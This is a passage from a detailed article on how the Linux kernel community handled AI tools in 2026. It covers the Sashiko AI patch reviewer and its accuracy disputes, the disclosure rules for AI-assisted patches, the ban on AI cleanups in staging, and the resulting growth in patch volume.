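Kroah-Hartman gave a second reason for treating AI-found bugs as public. On 8 May, he wrote that all modern language models feed their output back into the model for later runs, which makes it "totally public", and that even where they don't, outside companies monitor the output. In his slides for *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, he limits this claim to "network" models, which people use over the internet, and warns that others will see any bug found with one.

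This isn't true of all models. A downloaded model doesn't send its output anywhere by itself or learn from it, and he recommends in his slides running models locally because that "keeps everything private".

For hosted models, part of the claim is reasonable. The company that runs the service receives the code, the question and the answer, and its staff or software may examine them. Anyone who has promised to keep a bug confidential should consider that. But a bug is not public just because one company could read about it. Whether the company also trains on customers' data depends on the service and its terms. Kroah-Hartman offered no evidence that any bug had reached a second person in this way.

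The timing also counts against training on users' results as an explanation for the duplicates. Several people often reported the same bug on the same day or within two days, and a company would need much longer than that to collect the first person's results, train a new model on them and release it. A simpler explanation is that people with similar tools were searching the same code. Tarreau's experiment shows that this is enough to produce duplicates, because his model ran on his own machine and still found a bug that somebody else had found.

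So the rule doesn't depend on Kroah-Hartman's claim. It also applies to people who use local models. These protect a company's private code, but a stranger can still find the same bug in Linux.

### The months since May

Nobody has published a count of the security list's reports or duplicates since the rules changed, so the effect of the rules is hard to measure. The best early sign came before the May rules were in force, when Tarreau said that AI tools were already following his instructions.

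Reports kept arriving in large numbers. In the summary of his July talk, Kroah-Hartman asked networking developers what more the security team could do to reduce the developers' load. The new rules may have added to that load because, under them, reports go directly to maintainers, which saves the security team a step but doesn't reduce the number of reports. In May, Tarreau had written that some maintainers had never received a security report and could find an intimidating one written by a language model really painful. He wanted the security list to support them as well as handle private bugs.

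Kroah-Hartman's summer slides list funding for a full-time developer to help the team, along with the threat model, the requirement to write to maintainers and the request for a first patch. He doesn't name the developer or the funder. On 17 March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but it isn't known whether that money pays for the developer. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* (2026), Kroah-Hartman said at the time that grants alone would not solve the problem and that overworked maintainers needed help with triage.

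One person can make a real difference to a list of this size. If 25 to 70 reports still arrive each week, someone working 40 hours a week has about 35 to 95 minutes for each. That is probably enough to recognise duplicates and find the right maintainer, but not to fix many of the bugs.

Some of the useless reports concerned code that the developers could delete. On 27 November Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to remove vme_user, an experimental driver that no longer had any users. Language models were "falling all over themselves" to find security bugs in it, he wrote in the request reproduced in OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases*, and removing it would keep them from wasting everyone's time. People were evidently still sending such reports, although under the rules introduced six months earlier, reporters were supposed to leave unused code alone and treat bugs in experimental drivers as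 regular ones.

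## AI as a reviewer of kernel patches

Kroah-Hartman told The Register that kernel developers were mostly using AI for review, meaning checking patches before anyone merges them. A language model reads a proposed change and comments on faults it might introduce, much as another developer would on the mailing list. People also use the same kinds of model to search existing code, but a bug is easier to deal with before the patch is merged, while its author is still working on it. Correcting it then avoids a later bug report, a fix in the stable trees and a CVE number.

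Sashiko, named after a Japanese style of stitching that reinforces worn cloth, is the AI reviewer that most kernel developers now encounter. Roman Gushchin and his colleagues built it at Google. Gushchin (2026) announced it on 17 March, nine days before the interview appeared, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*.

### From choosing fixes to reading new patches

Kernel developers had used software to assess patches for years, but mostly after merging them. Julia Lawall and Sasha Levin, for example, used pattern matching to find patches for the stable releases. Levin's tool for this, AUTOSEL, at first only looked for certain keywords in patch descriptions, according to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025).

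By June 2025 Levin had switched AUTOSEL to language models. It converts every change in the kernel's history into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for changes with similar meanings, so that it can compare a new change with earlier ones that solved the same kind of problem. Several models vote on each candidate, and if enough are in favour, AUTOSEL emails the suggestion and the reasons for it to the mailing list. The stable maintainers still decide which patches to copy. By then they were reviewing around 100 a day, of which perhaps five or ten were worth copying, so a tool that could shortlist candidates was useful even if it made mistakes. The CVE team used much of the same system to look for changes that resembled earlier vulnerability fixes.

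Someone at Levin's talk asked whether the system could also check patches before they were merged. Levin said models could do it, but it would be a huge job and the models were still too expensive. Nine months later, Sashiko was checking every patch on the main kernel list, and Google was paying for it.

Much of the kernel knowledge that Sashiko's models use comes from a public collection of review prompts by Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta. Some of these written instructions for a language model describe how to carry out a review, and others are guides to particular parts of the kernel. Developers working on networking and on BPF, which lets small programs run inside the kernel, also use the prompts. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative* describes a version from February 2026 that divides a large patch into smaller tasks. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews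 Locally* recommends this approach for large patches and a single prompt for the rest.

### What happens to a patch

Suppose a developer posts a driver change to a public mailing list. Sashiko collects it and sends it to a language model, along with any files and earlier changes needed for context. At launch, the model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The model then goes over the patch seven times, looking for something different each time. Sashiko's documentation gives the order:

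1. whether the change makes sense as a whole, and whether it would break programs that rely on the kernel;
2. whether the code does what the description claims;
3. whether it goes wrong along any path, for example after a call that fails;
4. whether it releases memory and other resources once, and at the right time;
5. whether two processors could interfere with each other;
6. whether it lets an attacker read or overwrite memory;
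7. for drivers, whether it handles the hardware correctly.

Sashiko processes the results in four more stages. It merges duplicate concerns, then compares them with those it has already dismissed and keeps the ones that pass a check against the code. It verifies the remaining concerns and estimates the severity of each. Finally, it writes a polite email with comments placed between the lines of the patch, as is usual in kernel reviews.

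Unlike Mozilla's harness, Sashiko verifies its findings only by further reading, and none of its eleven stages runs the patched kernel. It can therefore review drivers for hardware that nobody has available, but a mistaken assumption about the code can survive every stage.

The first version only put its reviews on a website, where developers had to look for them. Gushchin planned to email them for the parts of the kernel whose maintainers asked for it, and to let each group of maintainers choose whether a review went to the author alone, the maintainers, volunteers or the whole list. By May the emails were going out. Developers can also run Sashiko on their own machines before posting a patch, but they have to pay for the model, and their code goes to whichever company runs it.

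Google pays for the computers and the model behind Sashiko's public service, according to the project's "About" page, and the Linux Foundation owns the program. In a summary of a mid-2026 talk, in Netdev's *new age tooling bof*, Gushchin wrote that most major parts of the kernel adopted Sashiko within a few months. In an abstract for an October talk, published in Linux Plumbers Conference's *AI-Assisted Open Source Development MC* (2026), Andrea Righi of NVIDIA called it the de facto standard for reviewing patches on the mailing lists.

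### The 53 per cent figure

Gushchin reported in his announcement that Sashiko found 53 per cent of an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs, all of which had got past human reviewers. News reports repeated that figure; the documentation gives 53.6 per cent. He identified the bugs through "Fixes" tags, which a tester can follow back to the change that introduced each bug. The tester can then have Sashiko review that change as though it were new and check whether the review mentions the bug.

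Gushchin thinks nobody could reach 100 per cent, because some of the bugs were build failures or performance problems that are hard or impossible to see by reading code. He says Sashiko began in the low 30s a couple of months earlier, and that better models, prompts and procedure brought it to the low 50s. With 1,000 cases the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. He doesn't say whether the team kept adjusting the prompts against the same 1,000 bugs, which would somewhat inflate the score. He also doesn't explain how he decided that a review had found a bug, so a comment that points at the right function for the wrong reason could count as a hit or a miss.

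This test can't show whether Sashiko is better than human reviewers, because a bug that a reviewer catches never gets into the kernel and so never gets into the test. The documentation suggests that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level because people missed every one of these bugs, but people score zero on this test by definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers post 100 patches with a bug in each and human reviewers catch 70. The test would contain only the other 30, and Sashiko would find 16 of them, but it might have missed half of the 70 that people caught.

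The figure does support using human review and Sashiko together. In the example, human review alone lets 30 bugs through, and adding Sashiko reduces that to 14 if the authors act on what it finds.

A bigger gap is that the test includes only patches with known bugs, so a reviewer that objected to every line would score close to 100 per cent. Gushchin knew this and asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to measure false positives. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), a memory management maintainer, replied the next day that he wasn't sure the kernel contained any, and that his own commits certainly didn't qualify.

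### How often the comments are wrong

Estimates of Sashiko's false positives differ. Gushchin said it was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked. The documentation gives a rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of those cases as a grey zone. Stoakes had already seen it get quite a bit wrong. He found it much noisier than Mason's prompts run through Claude and thought it was too early to send its reviews by email. Even so, he was about to fix some bugs it had found in his own patches.

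Two months later, Kozlowski (2026) estimated in *Stop false review statements* that 80 to 90 per cent of Sashiko's findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck disagreed, replying that 80 to 90 per cent of the findings he had seen were right. After several weeks, he trusted its reviews significantly more than human reviews, and he had seen it find bugs in patches that human reviewers had already approved.

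Both men may be describing their own mail accurately, because they look after different parts of the kernel and Sashiko is better informed about some parts than others. They may also be counting differently. Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management and wants to make more use of Sashiko, put its hit rate on actual bugs at about 60 per cent. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) recounts Stoakes's objection that this was the share of reviews that identified a real bug, not the share of comments that were right.

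The share of reviews that contain a real bug does not determine the share of findings that are correct. Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, collected 204 reviews of memory management patches and extracted 466 findings from them, or about 2.3 per review. If Morton's 60 per cent holds for this sample, 122 of the reviews contain a real bug. If each of those contains only one correct finding, 26 per cent of all the findings are right. If instead the only mistakes are a single wrong finding in each of the other 82 reviews, 82 per cent are right. Morton's figure is therefore consistent with rates close to both Kozlowski's estimate and Roeck's.

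An AI reviewer's most harmful mistakes are the plausible ones. Fuad Tabba, who works at Google and has contributed to Sashiko, describes in *Citation Needed* (2026) how it reported bugs that rest on details of a processor's design that don't exist. Marc Zyngier had complained on the mailing list about AI agents that get "creative about specifications", because such a report is close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it. Tabba argues that a finding like this does more harm than a missed bug. That can't be true of every missed bug, since some are vulnerabilities. He also worries that enough bad findings will make people ignore the tool. By May this had happened with Kozlowski, who had stopped reading its reviews and sent in a patch to stop the emails.

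### Old bugs in a new patch's review

Sashiko's comments can also be unwelcome when they are correct, because it reads the code around a patch and may report an older bug to whoever changed something nearby. Exelbierd suspected that this was annoying people, and that Sashiko might report the same old bugs again with every patch to the same file.

The second suspicion was wrong. He compared the text of reviews across 16 parts of the kernel and found only one pair of very similar findings, both on similar patches from the same author. So Sashiko's reviews didn't have the security list's problem with duplicates.

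The first was partly right. About 9 per cent of findings concerned old bugs, 72 per cent the patch itself, and 12 per cent the way the patch interacted with existing code. Exelbierd's patterns couldn't classify the rest. Four-fifths of the reviews mentioned no old bugs, but in the remaining fifth, discussion of them took up 28 per cent of the text on average, and in a few reviews more than three-quarters.

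Exelbierd sorted the findings by looking for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch". A comment on an old bug that lacked such a phrase would have been misclassified, so 9 per cent may be too low. He also didn't check whether any of the findings were correct.

He considers the comments on interactions the most valuable. They are the longest, averaging 103 words, because they have to explain how the existing code behaves before explaining how the new code breaks it. A human reviewer would need to know both pieces of code to write such a comment.

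In an April exchange about networking code, one developer worried that if reviews left out old bugs to spare patch authors, those bugs would stay in the kernel forever. He thought reporting them along with new ones at least gave them a chance of being fixed, and he suggested making that choice separately for each part of the kernel. Another participant wondered whether the model could also write the fixes, since it would already have the context from the review. The reply was a bet that this would work for fewer than half of them.

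### Who has to answer the reviewer

Within days of the launch, Morton proposed requiring developers to respond to Sashiko's feedback on their memory management patches. Stoakes and other maintainers objected, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Morton's first rule is not to add bugs, and a reviewer that finds bugs people miss helps with that. Stoakes was concerned about the extra work for maintainers who already had too much. But in April he wrote that language models were very good at code review and that he was "very much excited" about using them for it, as long as the developers worked out how to fit them into their routine.

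Maintainers, as well as patch authors, spend time checking AI reviews. When a developer went through Sashiko's comments on a network driver in April, Kicinski (2026), in *net/mlx5e*, thanked him for "reviewing the review", which otherwise takes a lot of maintainer time. Another of the driver's developers replied that they now ran three AI tools on every change to keep trivial problems from reaching the mailing list. This moves the checking to the people who wrote the code and know it best, but it suits a company with a budget for models better than it does a volunteer.

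In the thread Kozlowski had started, Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, accepted that maintainers could use these reviews if they wished, but strongly opposed forcing authors to act on them. He pointed out that an inexperienced human reviewer also makes noise at first but learns from the replies, whereas answering a bot teaches it nothing. He also thought developers should be free to avoid the tools on ethical grounds. Mauro Carvalho Chehab disagreed and wanted authors to consider reports from any bot, whatever its technology and whoever paid for it. He argued that a tool with even 20 or 30 per cent of a human reviewer's accuracy would be worth having if it was good at catching exploitable security bugs. But he had received nine emails about a series of 13 patches, and would have preferred a single short one.

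Kozlowski objected that Sashiko had begun to send a "Reviewed-by" line, which developers use to vouch for one another's work, when it found nothing wrong with a patch. Roeck saw nothing in the rules against this. Corbet, who wrote the rules, said that he had been thinking of human reviewers and that including bots seemed a stretch. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops tools for handling kernel patches, objected that software copies the people named in these lines on later messages about the change, and a bot's address would help no one.

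Kroah-Hartman agreed that automated tools shouldn't add such tags, and suggested that Sashiko report a clean result in ordinary text that the developers' software would not pick up. Gushchin, who had only wanted to save maintainers a visit to the website, stopped sending the tags and accepted the suggestion within minutes.

Jani Nikula of Intel explained that parts of the graphics driver code require at least two people to have been involved in every change, and that the tag is one way to show it. He expected the requirement to remain even if developers found a way to record AI reviews. Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 file system, takes a similar view, though he likes Sashiko. He has said that it reduces his workload, but also that the kernel would be in serious trouble if people stopped reviewing.

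### Guides that somebody has to keep correct

Tabba blames the invented hardware details mostly on the guides. A model learns about a part of the kernel from these guides, including rules that the code depends on but doesn't state, and it guesses when a guide lacks detail. A better model would guess less often, but maintainers can't do much about the model, whereas they can correct a guide.

Gushchin told users in March that he couldn't look into every false positive himself. He advised them to read a number of Sashiko's reviews and add its recurring mistakes to the prompts. In April, Mason acknowledged that the guides were mostly AI-generated, but agreed that people had to check such material very closely. A mistake in a guide is worse than a mistake in one review because the model will repeat it for every patch the guide covers.

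Tabba has seen this with the guides he wrote for Arm processors and for KVM, the kernel's system for running virtual machines. The guides catch real bugs, but one claim in them was wrong from the start, and another was right until somebody changed the code. He proposes giving each guide a named owner and a source for every claim. Each rule would also have a test, a real patch with a known verdict, which the owner could rerun after a change. He admits there is still no mechanical way to check that a model with correct information reaches the right conclusion.

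Developers had discussed the guides at the 2026 Linux Storage, Filesystem, Memory Management and BPF Summit. Tabba said there was support for moving them into the kernel source tree, where changes to them would go through the same review as code. The developers did not settle what standard the guides would have to meet or who would be responsible for them. Tabba put those questions on the agenda for the October conference and offered to take responsibility for the first guide.

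### Several models, and who pays for them

The networking maintainers have tried to reduce the errors by using more models. In a message of 18 August, which davidgerard quotes, they wrote that they were "completely overwhelmed, of course". Their "glimmer of hope" was that Meta had helped them get enough money and access to have several leading models review each patch, which removed some hallucinations.

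A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that each of three models finds a given bug with probability 0.53, the rate Gushchin measured, and raises a given false alarm with an invented probability of 0.2. If the models err independently, the chance that at least two of them report the same thing is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

which comes to 54 per cent for the bug and 10 per cent for the false alarm. Requiring two votes would therefore halve the false alarms and lose no bugs overall. Passing on everything that any of the three reported would catch 90 per cent of the bugs, but let through 49 per cent of the false alarms.

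Real models don't err independently, because they have learned from much of the same text. If they all read the same guide, an error in it can mislead all three. The networking maintainers claim only that "some" hallucinations disappear, which is about what one would expect. Using three models also costs roughly three times as much.

Meta's help with that cost drew scorn. One person replying to davidgerard compared it to a protection racket, because companies whose models had produced the flood of patches and reports were now supplying the tools to filter them. The comparison has some merit, although maintainers receive the patches and reports whether or not they accept the tools.

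In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) had made the argument more calmly in March. Sashiko's code is open source, but it runs on a proprietary model, and the public service lasts only as long as somebody donates the computing time. He recalled that Google once gave developers free phones, but they now have to buy their own. He hoped that when free AI ended too, the community would not have let its own ability to review code decline. Sashiko works with models from several companies, so the developers could replace Google as a supplier. They would still need a sponsor, though Meta's funding shows that a second one can be found.

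In *AI in Linux*, the open source developer Drew DeVault (2026) objects to the funding and to what he sees as a growing expectation that every contributor will deal with Sashiko's comments. He is willing to believe that the reviews contain good insights, but people who disliked AI could once avoid it by not using it to write their patches. He also holds the AI companies responsible for rising hardware prices and energy use, and thinks that Linux is lending them its reputation. Torvalds had already rejected this line of argument in July, writing that the kernel project was about technology and that anyone who had a problem with its use of AI could fork the code or walk away. DeVault replies that nobody could realistically maintain a separate version of something so large.

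In a passage of the August message that another reader quoted, the networking maintainers were already considering using language models for more than review. They might leave busy work to the models, such as editing patch descriptions and "maybe applying patches" that already had "Reviewed-by" tags from people they trusted. If a model can merge a patch because it has such a tag, it becomes much more important that a person gave the tag.

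## Which AI-written patches the kernel accepts

A language model may write an entire kernel patch, as long as a person vouches for it. Individual maintainers can still reject AI-written patches, and Kroah-Hartman now refuses nearly all of them for the drivers that newcomers practise on.

### Who signs for the code

In August 2025 the kernel developers had no agreed rule on AI-written patches. Corbet (2025), in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, wrote that AI coding tools had left the kernel fairly untouched, and that nobody had flooded it with AI-written memory management patches "yet". Later that year Sasha Levin asked senior kernel developers at their annual Maintainers Summit for a consensus he could write down. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must take responsibility for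 every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that people should disclose their tools. The resulting rules came out with Linux 7.0.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* sets out the current rules. All code must be compatible with version 2 of the GPL, the licence that obliges anyone who distributes a modified kernel to offer its source code. The rules also state that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". A contributor uses this tag to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Only a human can legally certify this. The human must also review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

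This makes it clear whom to blame, but a maintainer can't tell from a sign-off whether the sender studied the patch. During the drafting of a companion document on tool-generated content in general, some developers worried that it would give maintainers too little power to deal with large volumes of poor submissions. The January draft, *[PATCH] [v5] Documentation*, added a section to reassure them, based closely on a text by Lorenzo Stoakes.

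The documentation also gives AI assistants nine steps for finding and fixing bugs. Many repeat the reporting rules from May, but some go further. The assistant has to read the process documents in full instead of searching them for keywords. It should write the fix in the same session it found the bug, while its reasoning is still available. It has to say if it couldn't build or test something, and it "must never send anything itself".

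An assistant without a reproducer may verify its fix by "re-running a complete analysis". This requirement is looser than it looks, because a model that misread the code can check its work by reading the same code again.

### A label that depends on honesty

Until the autumn of 2026, a contributor also had to add an Assisted-by tag. At first it listed the AI tool's name and version, followed by any specialised analysis programs, not counting compilers and text editors.

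On 1 July Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave developers little information. His patch shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", the form used in the September version of the rules. Either form recorded only that a model had played some part, so a patch that a model had found, written and described carried the same label as one in which it had tidied up a sentence. In the debate that followed, Boris Burkov asked how much help from a model should require the tag.

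The day after Brauner's patch, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag altogether in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). He wrote that not everyone used the tag, that it advertised AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the information was for.

Kroah-Hartman answered the first point with "Then let's move to get people to follow it." He didn't care about the advertising, and told people to make up a name if they liked. He wanted to know when someone had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly. His own tags, such as "gregkh_clanker_t1000", already showed that a machine was involved but not which model it was running.

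Reviewers have good reason to want to know when a patch was written with AI. A beginner's mistakes often show in clumsy code, but a model can write a tidy patch that stops a crash by hiding the bug. Reviewers of such a patch need to spend less time on its style and more on checking whether its explanation is true.

Contributors could dishonestly leave the tag out. Ted Ts'o compared it to a tax return. Some people lie on theirs, but that is no reason to stop asking, and tax evasion finally put Al Capone in prison. On this view, requiring the tag is useful even when people leave it out, because a maintainer who catches them can point to a broken rule. Corbet thought that most people who broke the rules weren't lying, and that ignorance was one of the biggest reasons. In the discussion of Brauner's patch, he also mentioned that at least one maintainer stripped out the tags before applying patches.

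In October Levin reported that about 10 per cent of the 18,533 commits (recorded source changes) in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test version, had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The count leaves out commits that only join two lines of development. Levin concluded that maintainers could not rely on the tag, because many contributors had never heard of it and others left it out on purpose.

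How much a maintainer can learn from a missing label depends on how many contributors use AI without declaring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model helped with 40 of every 100 patches and contributors labelled ten of those. The 90 unlabelled patches would then include 30 that a model helped with, or one in three. A maintainer would learn very little from a missing label, since the chance for any patch was already 40 per cent. But if a model helped with only 12 in 100 and ten were still labelled, just two of the 90 unlabelled patches would be AI-assisted, and a missing label would be quite informative. Nobody knows the true share, although Linuxiac reports that developers are thought to use AI far more widely than the tags suggest.

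Levin's proposal followed the Maintainers Summit's decision in Prague on 8 October to end the requirement. Kroah-Hartman had defended the tag three months earlier but now supported removing it. By early November it was no longer in the documentation.

Contributors should still disclose AI help, although they no longer have a standard line for it, so Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), goes too far. According to LWN's account of the summit, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the maintainers still wanted to know how people had made their patches and suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. Laurent Pinchart had also pointed out in July that the companion document on generated content includes a request for contributors to disclose their use of such tools, and Levin's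 proposal didn't change that document.

Cover letters are also harder to count, because they stay in the mailing list archives and don't enter the source history, and a patch sent on its own usually has none. With the tag, anyone could list the labelled commits and trace later "Fixes" tags back to them to see how often they had introduced bugs. The result would have been rough because so many people left the tag out, but even a rough comparison will now take much more work for new patches.

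### Cleanups in the staging drivers

In mid-July Kroah-Hartman received 61 patches for a Wi-Fi driver in drivers/staging, the kernel's staging area. After he criticised them, the sender apologised for the mess and admitted to using a model to suggest ways to reorganise the code, draft some of the wordy descriptions, and help replace the driver's own security code with the kernel's standard version. The sender had removed the dead code and other leftovers by hand. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *[PATCH 00/61] staging*, replied that the sender should have disclosed the model's use in an Assisted-by tag.

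Less than three weeks later, on 3 August, Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject AI-generated patches to staging even if the sender disclosed the use of AI. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* quotes him calling the influx of these patches an "onslaught". The only exception is for security fixes, which the sender must test on real hardware, with a description of the test.

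He explained in the announcement, which Linux Pro Magazine quotes, that staging is full of easy cleanups that let new developers learn the process "in a safe and friendly way". Anyone who has a model do them, he wrote, is "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose of it existing in the first place".

The rule can be reconciled with his praise of the tools in March, which concerned missing error checks. A correct fix for one of those is useful whoever wrote it. Removing an unused function from a staging driver makes hardly any difference to users. The kernel benefits mainly because a newcomer learns how to write, describe and revise a patch, and because a maintainer gets to know somebody who may one day fix harder things. If a model writes the cleanup, the maintainer still has to review it, but the newcomer learns much less. A capable model could also use up the easy tasks within days.

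The people using the tools also differ in how well they can judge the patches. Kroah-Hartman can read 60 patches and discard the bad third, but a first-time contributor probably can't tell which ones are bad.

The hardware condition excludes most people who scan the source code in bulk, since few of them own the devices. The exception may be even narrower, because a bug in an experimental driver is a regular bug under the threat model, so on a strict reading hardly anything in staging could count as a security fix. Kroah-Hartman put "security issues" in quotation marks in the announcement, and he presumably meant flaws that the tools report as security issues, such as a missing length check.

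A reader asked what would stop people from trying until they caught him off guard. gregkh answered that it is very obvious when a newbie is using a model, and that the announcement was a warning not to try. He can only judge by the cases he noticed, though he may be right about beginners who suddenly write long, polished explanations. Other readers wanted him to be stricter. One suggested rejecting everything an offender sent afterwards until they had regained his trust, and another suggested a ban throughout the kernel unless a human had completely rewritten the model's output.

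He has kept the rule limited to staging. By August, according to It's FOSS, other contributors were sending patches to other parts of the kernel with the same kind of clanker tag he uses.

### How many more patches

*Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier 2026) reports that Torvalds, in an on-stage interview on 20 May, estimated that the last two releases had about 20 per cent more commits. This is compatible with Kroah-Hartman's remark the same month that he could see no real increase in bug fixes, because commits also include new features and cleanups.

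Over the summer, the increase reached the late release candidates, which are test versions that are supposed to get smaller as a release approaches. According to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*, Torvalds called the sixth candidate for Linux 7.2 the biggest in years by number of commits. A week later he described the large seventh candidate as part of a "new normal" and attributed the volume of fixes to people reviewing code with AI tools.

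AI tools would have this effect even if every fix were right. Late release candidates are mainly for catching regressions, which are things that worked in the previous version but break in the new one. Regressions become fewer as developers fix them, but a model searching old code can find a ten-year-old bug in any week of the cycle, so fixes for old bugs don't taper off. Neowin reports that when a fifth release candidate came out too big, Torvalds promised to be "a bit more hardnosed" about fixes for long-standing, non-critical problems so late in the cycle. Such fixes can wait for the next version, and each one carries a small risk of breaking something just before release.

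Linux 7.3 also had a busy start. In *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, Constantin (2026) counted 615 commits from 292 contributors in the second release candidate, which is normally quiet. Torvalds wrote on 6 September that the size might be random, but that everyone would blame AI because it was "an easy thing to blame", and added a winking emoticon. Constantin noted that the Assisted-by tags could help show whether AI was responsible, but that nobody had published a count, which Levin did a month later.

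His figures allow a rough comparison with 2025, when the kernel had 78,209 changes. At one release every eight to nine weeks, that is about 12,000 to 13,500 changes per release. Linux 7.3 had 18,533 by its seventh release candidate, which is 37 to 54 per cent more. That is well above Torvalds's 20 per cent from May, although single releases vary and the two totals may not have been counted in quite the same way.

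About 1,850 of those commits carried the tag, while the increase over 2025 was between 5,000 and 6,500. Even if nobody would have written any of the tagged patches without AI, which is unlikely, they would account for only about a third of the growth. The count doesn't show how much of the rest is unlabelled AI work, fixes that people wrote by hand for bugs an AI had found, or growth unrelated to AI.

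In November, when the second release candidate for Linux 7.4 came out, Torvalds wondered whether the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relays The Register's summary that the worst may be over. The second candidate was large, but Torvalds explained that part of it was code he had held back from the first because he had been busy and the first was already very big. Its size is therefore poor evidence of whether AI fixes are increasing or decreasing.

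He also said that month that AI-written fixes had outnumbered bug reports in BPF, according to Tom's Hardware. If other parts of the kernel follow, maintainers will get more bug reports that come with fixes, as the May rules ask, but they will still have to read each fix. The memory management reviewer who stepped down over AI slop that same month expected things to get worse and said "we're only at the start of this", Tom's Hardware reported.

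### Bugs that nobody can trace

LPAR, a blog whose author strongly opposes the kernel's use of AI, objects that without the tag nobody will easily be able to tell whether a serious defect came from a model. This is partly right, but the old tag would have missed most such cases if AI use is as common as people suspect. Developers can still find and repair a defect without the tag, because the source history shows which change introduced it and who signed off on it.

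Torvalds rejects treating AI as a special danger. When Pinchart argued in October that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them, Torvalds replied that he would not make "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". He asks only that developers understand what their programs do, and he suggested sarcastically that they should also give up compilers to prove it.

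The comparison with compilers is weak. Programmers seldom check a compiler's output because it almost always translates their code faithfully. A model has to infer what they want, and Kroah-Hartman found about a third of its patches wrong. Torvalds was also attacking a ban, whereas Pinchart had asked for clear expectations. The kernel did have a ban like the one Torvalds was ridiculing, since Kroah-Hartman had barred AI cleanups from staging two months earlier.

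Torvalds used AI in August to trace a graphics bug, and in October he posted ten patches written with Anthropic's Claude Code. They address an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file at once. The New Stack, quoted by Slashdot, reported that Claude wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. He ran the benchmarks himself. One artificial test ran 23 times faster, though he warned that no real workload would see such a gain.

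Other developers then found a race condition in the patches, a bug whose result depends on which of two operations finishes first. They also raised concerns about how the code would behave when the kernel needed to take memory back. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

Human reviewers caught the problem before anyone merged the code. But these patches came from Torvalds, the project's best-known developer, so they were bound to attract expert readers. A routine patch to an obscure driver may be read by only one tired maintainer. Torvalds had also prepared more carefully than most people would. He told the summit that he had needed six months to set up his tool so that it stopped giving bad responses, and that he ended every session with a couple of hours of cleanup.

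### Copyright

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open source projects have banned or sharply limited AI contributions because of slop, copyright and licensing. She gives no count of these projects, but worries about copyright and licensing are common.

A model may reproduce code from its training data whose licence doesn't allow its use in Linux. The kernel's rules make the person who signs off responsible for this, but that person has no reliable way to check, because a model doesn't reliably show where its output came from. The risk is small for a two-line length check, because there are few ways to write one. It grows with longer pieces of new code, such as a whole driver.

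LPAR raises the other worry, that nobody may own the code. Under the US Copyright Office's guidance, a person who registers a work made partly with AI can claim only the human contribution and has to say which part that is. LPAR argues that once nobody can tell the human-written parts of Linux from the AI-written ones, its developers won't be able to enforce the GPL, and companies will be free to make their own versions proprietary.

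That conclusion goes too far. The great majority of the kernel's 40 million lines are older than these tools, and mixing in code that nobody owns doesn't cancel the rights of the people who wrote the rest. The Assisted-by tag wouldn't have helped much, because it marked whole patches without showing which lines a model had written. The problem could become real for new parts of the kernel written mostly by models, where a company might copy the code and argue that no human author has a claim to it. According to LWN's report from the summit, the developers were concerned about companies using AI to maintain private kernels but didn't see much they could do.

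### Where new developers would come from

Kroah-Hartman wrote the staging rule to protect a place for beginners. Two months later, Torvalds told the summit that it was time to make contributing code harder for new people. He said that people like Kroah-Hartman had spent years teaching others how to take part and should stop.

Torvalds's long cleanup passes need more than a free account with an AI company allows, so LWN's reporter asked whether the cost would shut out bright newcomers whom the project would like to keep. Torvalds replied that the project wants only serious developers, and that being serious includes having enough resources. LPAR takes this as proof that contributors will soon need a company behind them.

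Torvalds has to deal with maintainers being short of time when a newcomer with a model can send 61 patches at once. But few people can judge a patch, and most of them learned by writing patches that others corrected, as Kroah-Hartman did with his first driver. If the project stops teaching beginners, it will save reviewing time now but have too few reviewers later, unless companies train them or models become good enough to need less checking.

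Kroah-Hartman decides what goes into staging, so a beginner without a paid account can still send him a cleanup written by hand.

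## How serious the bugs found with AI are

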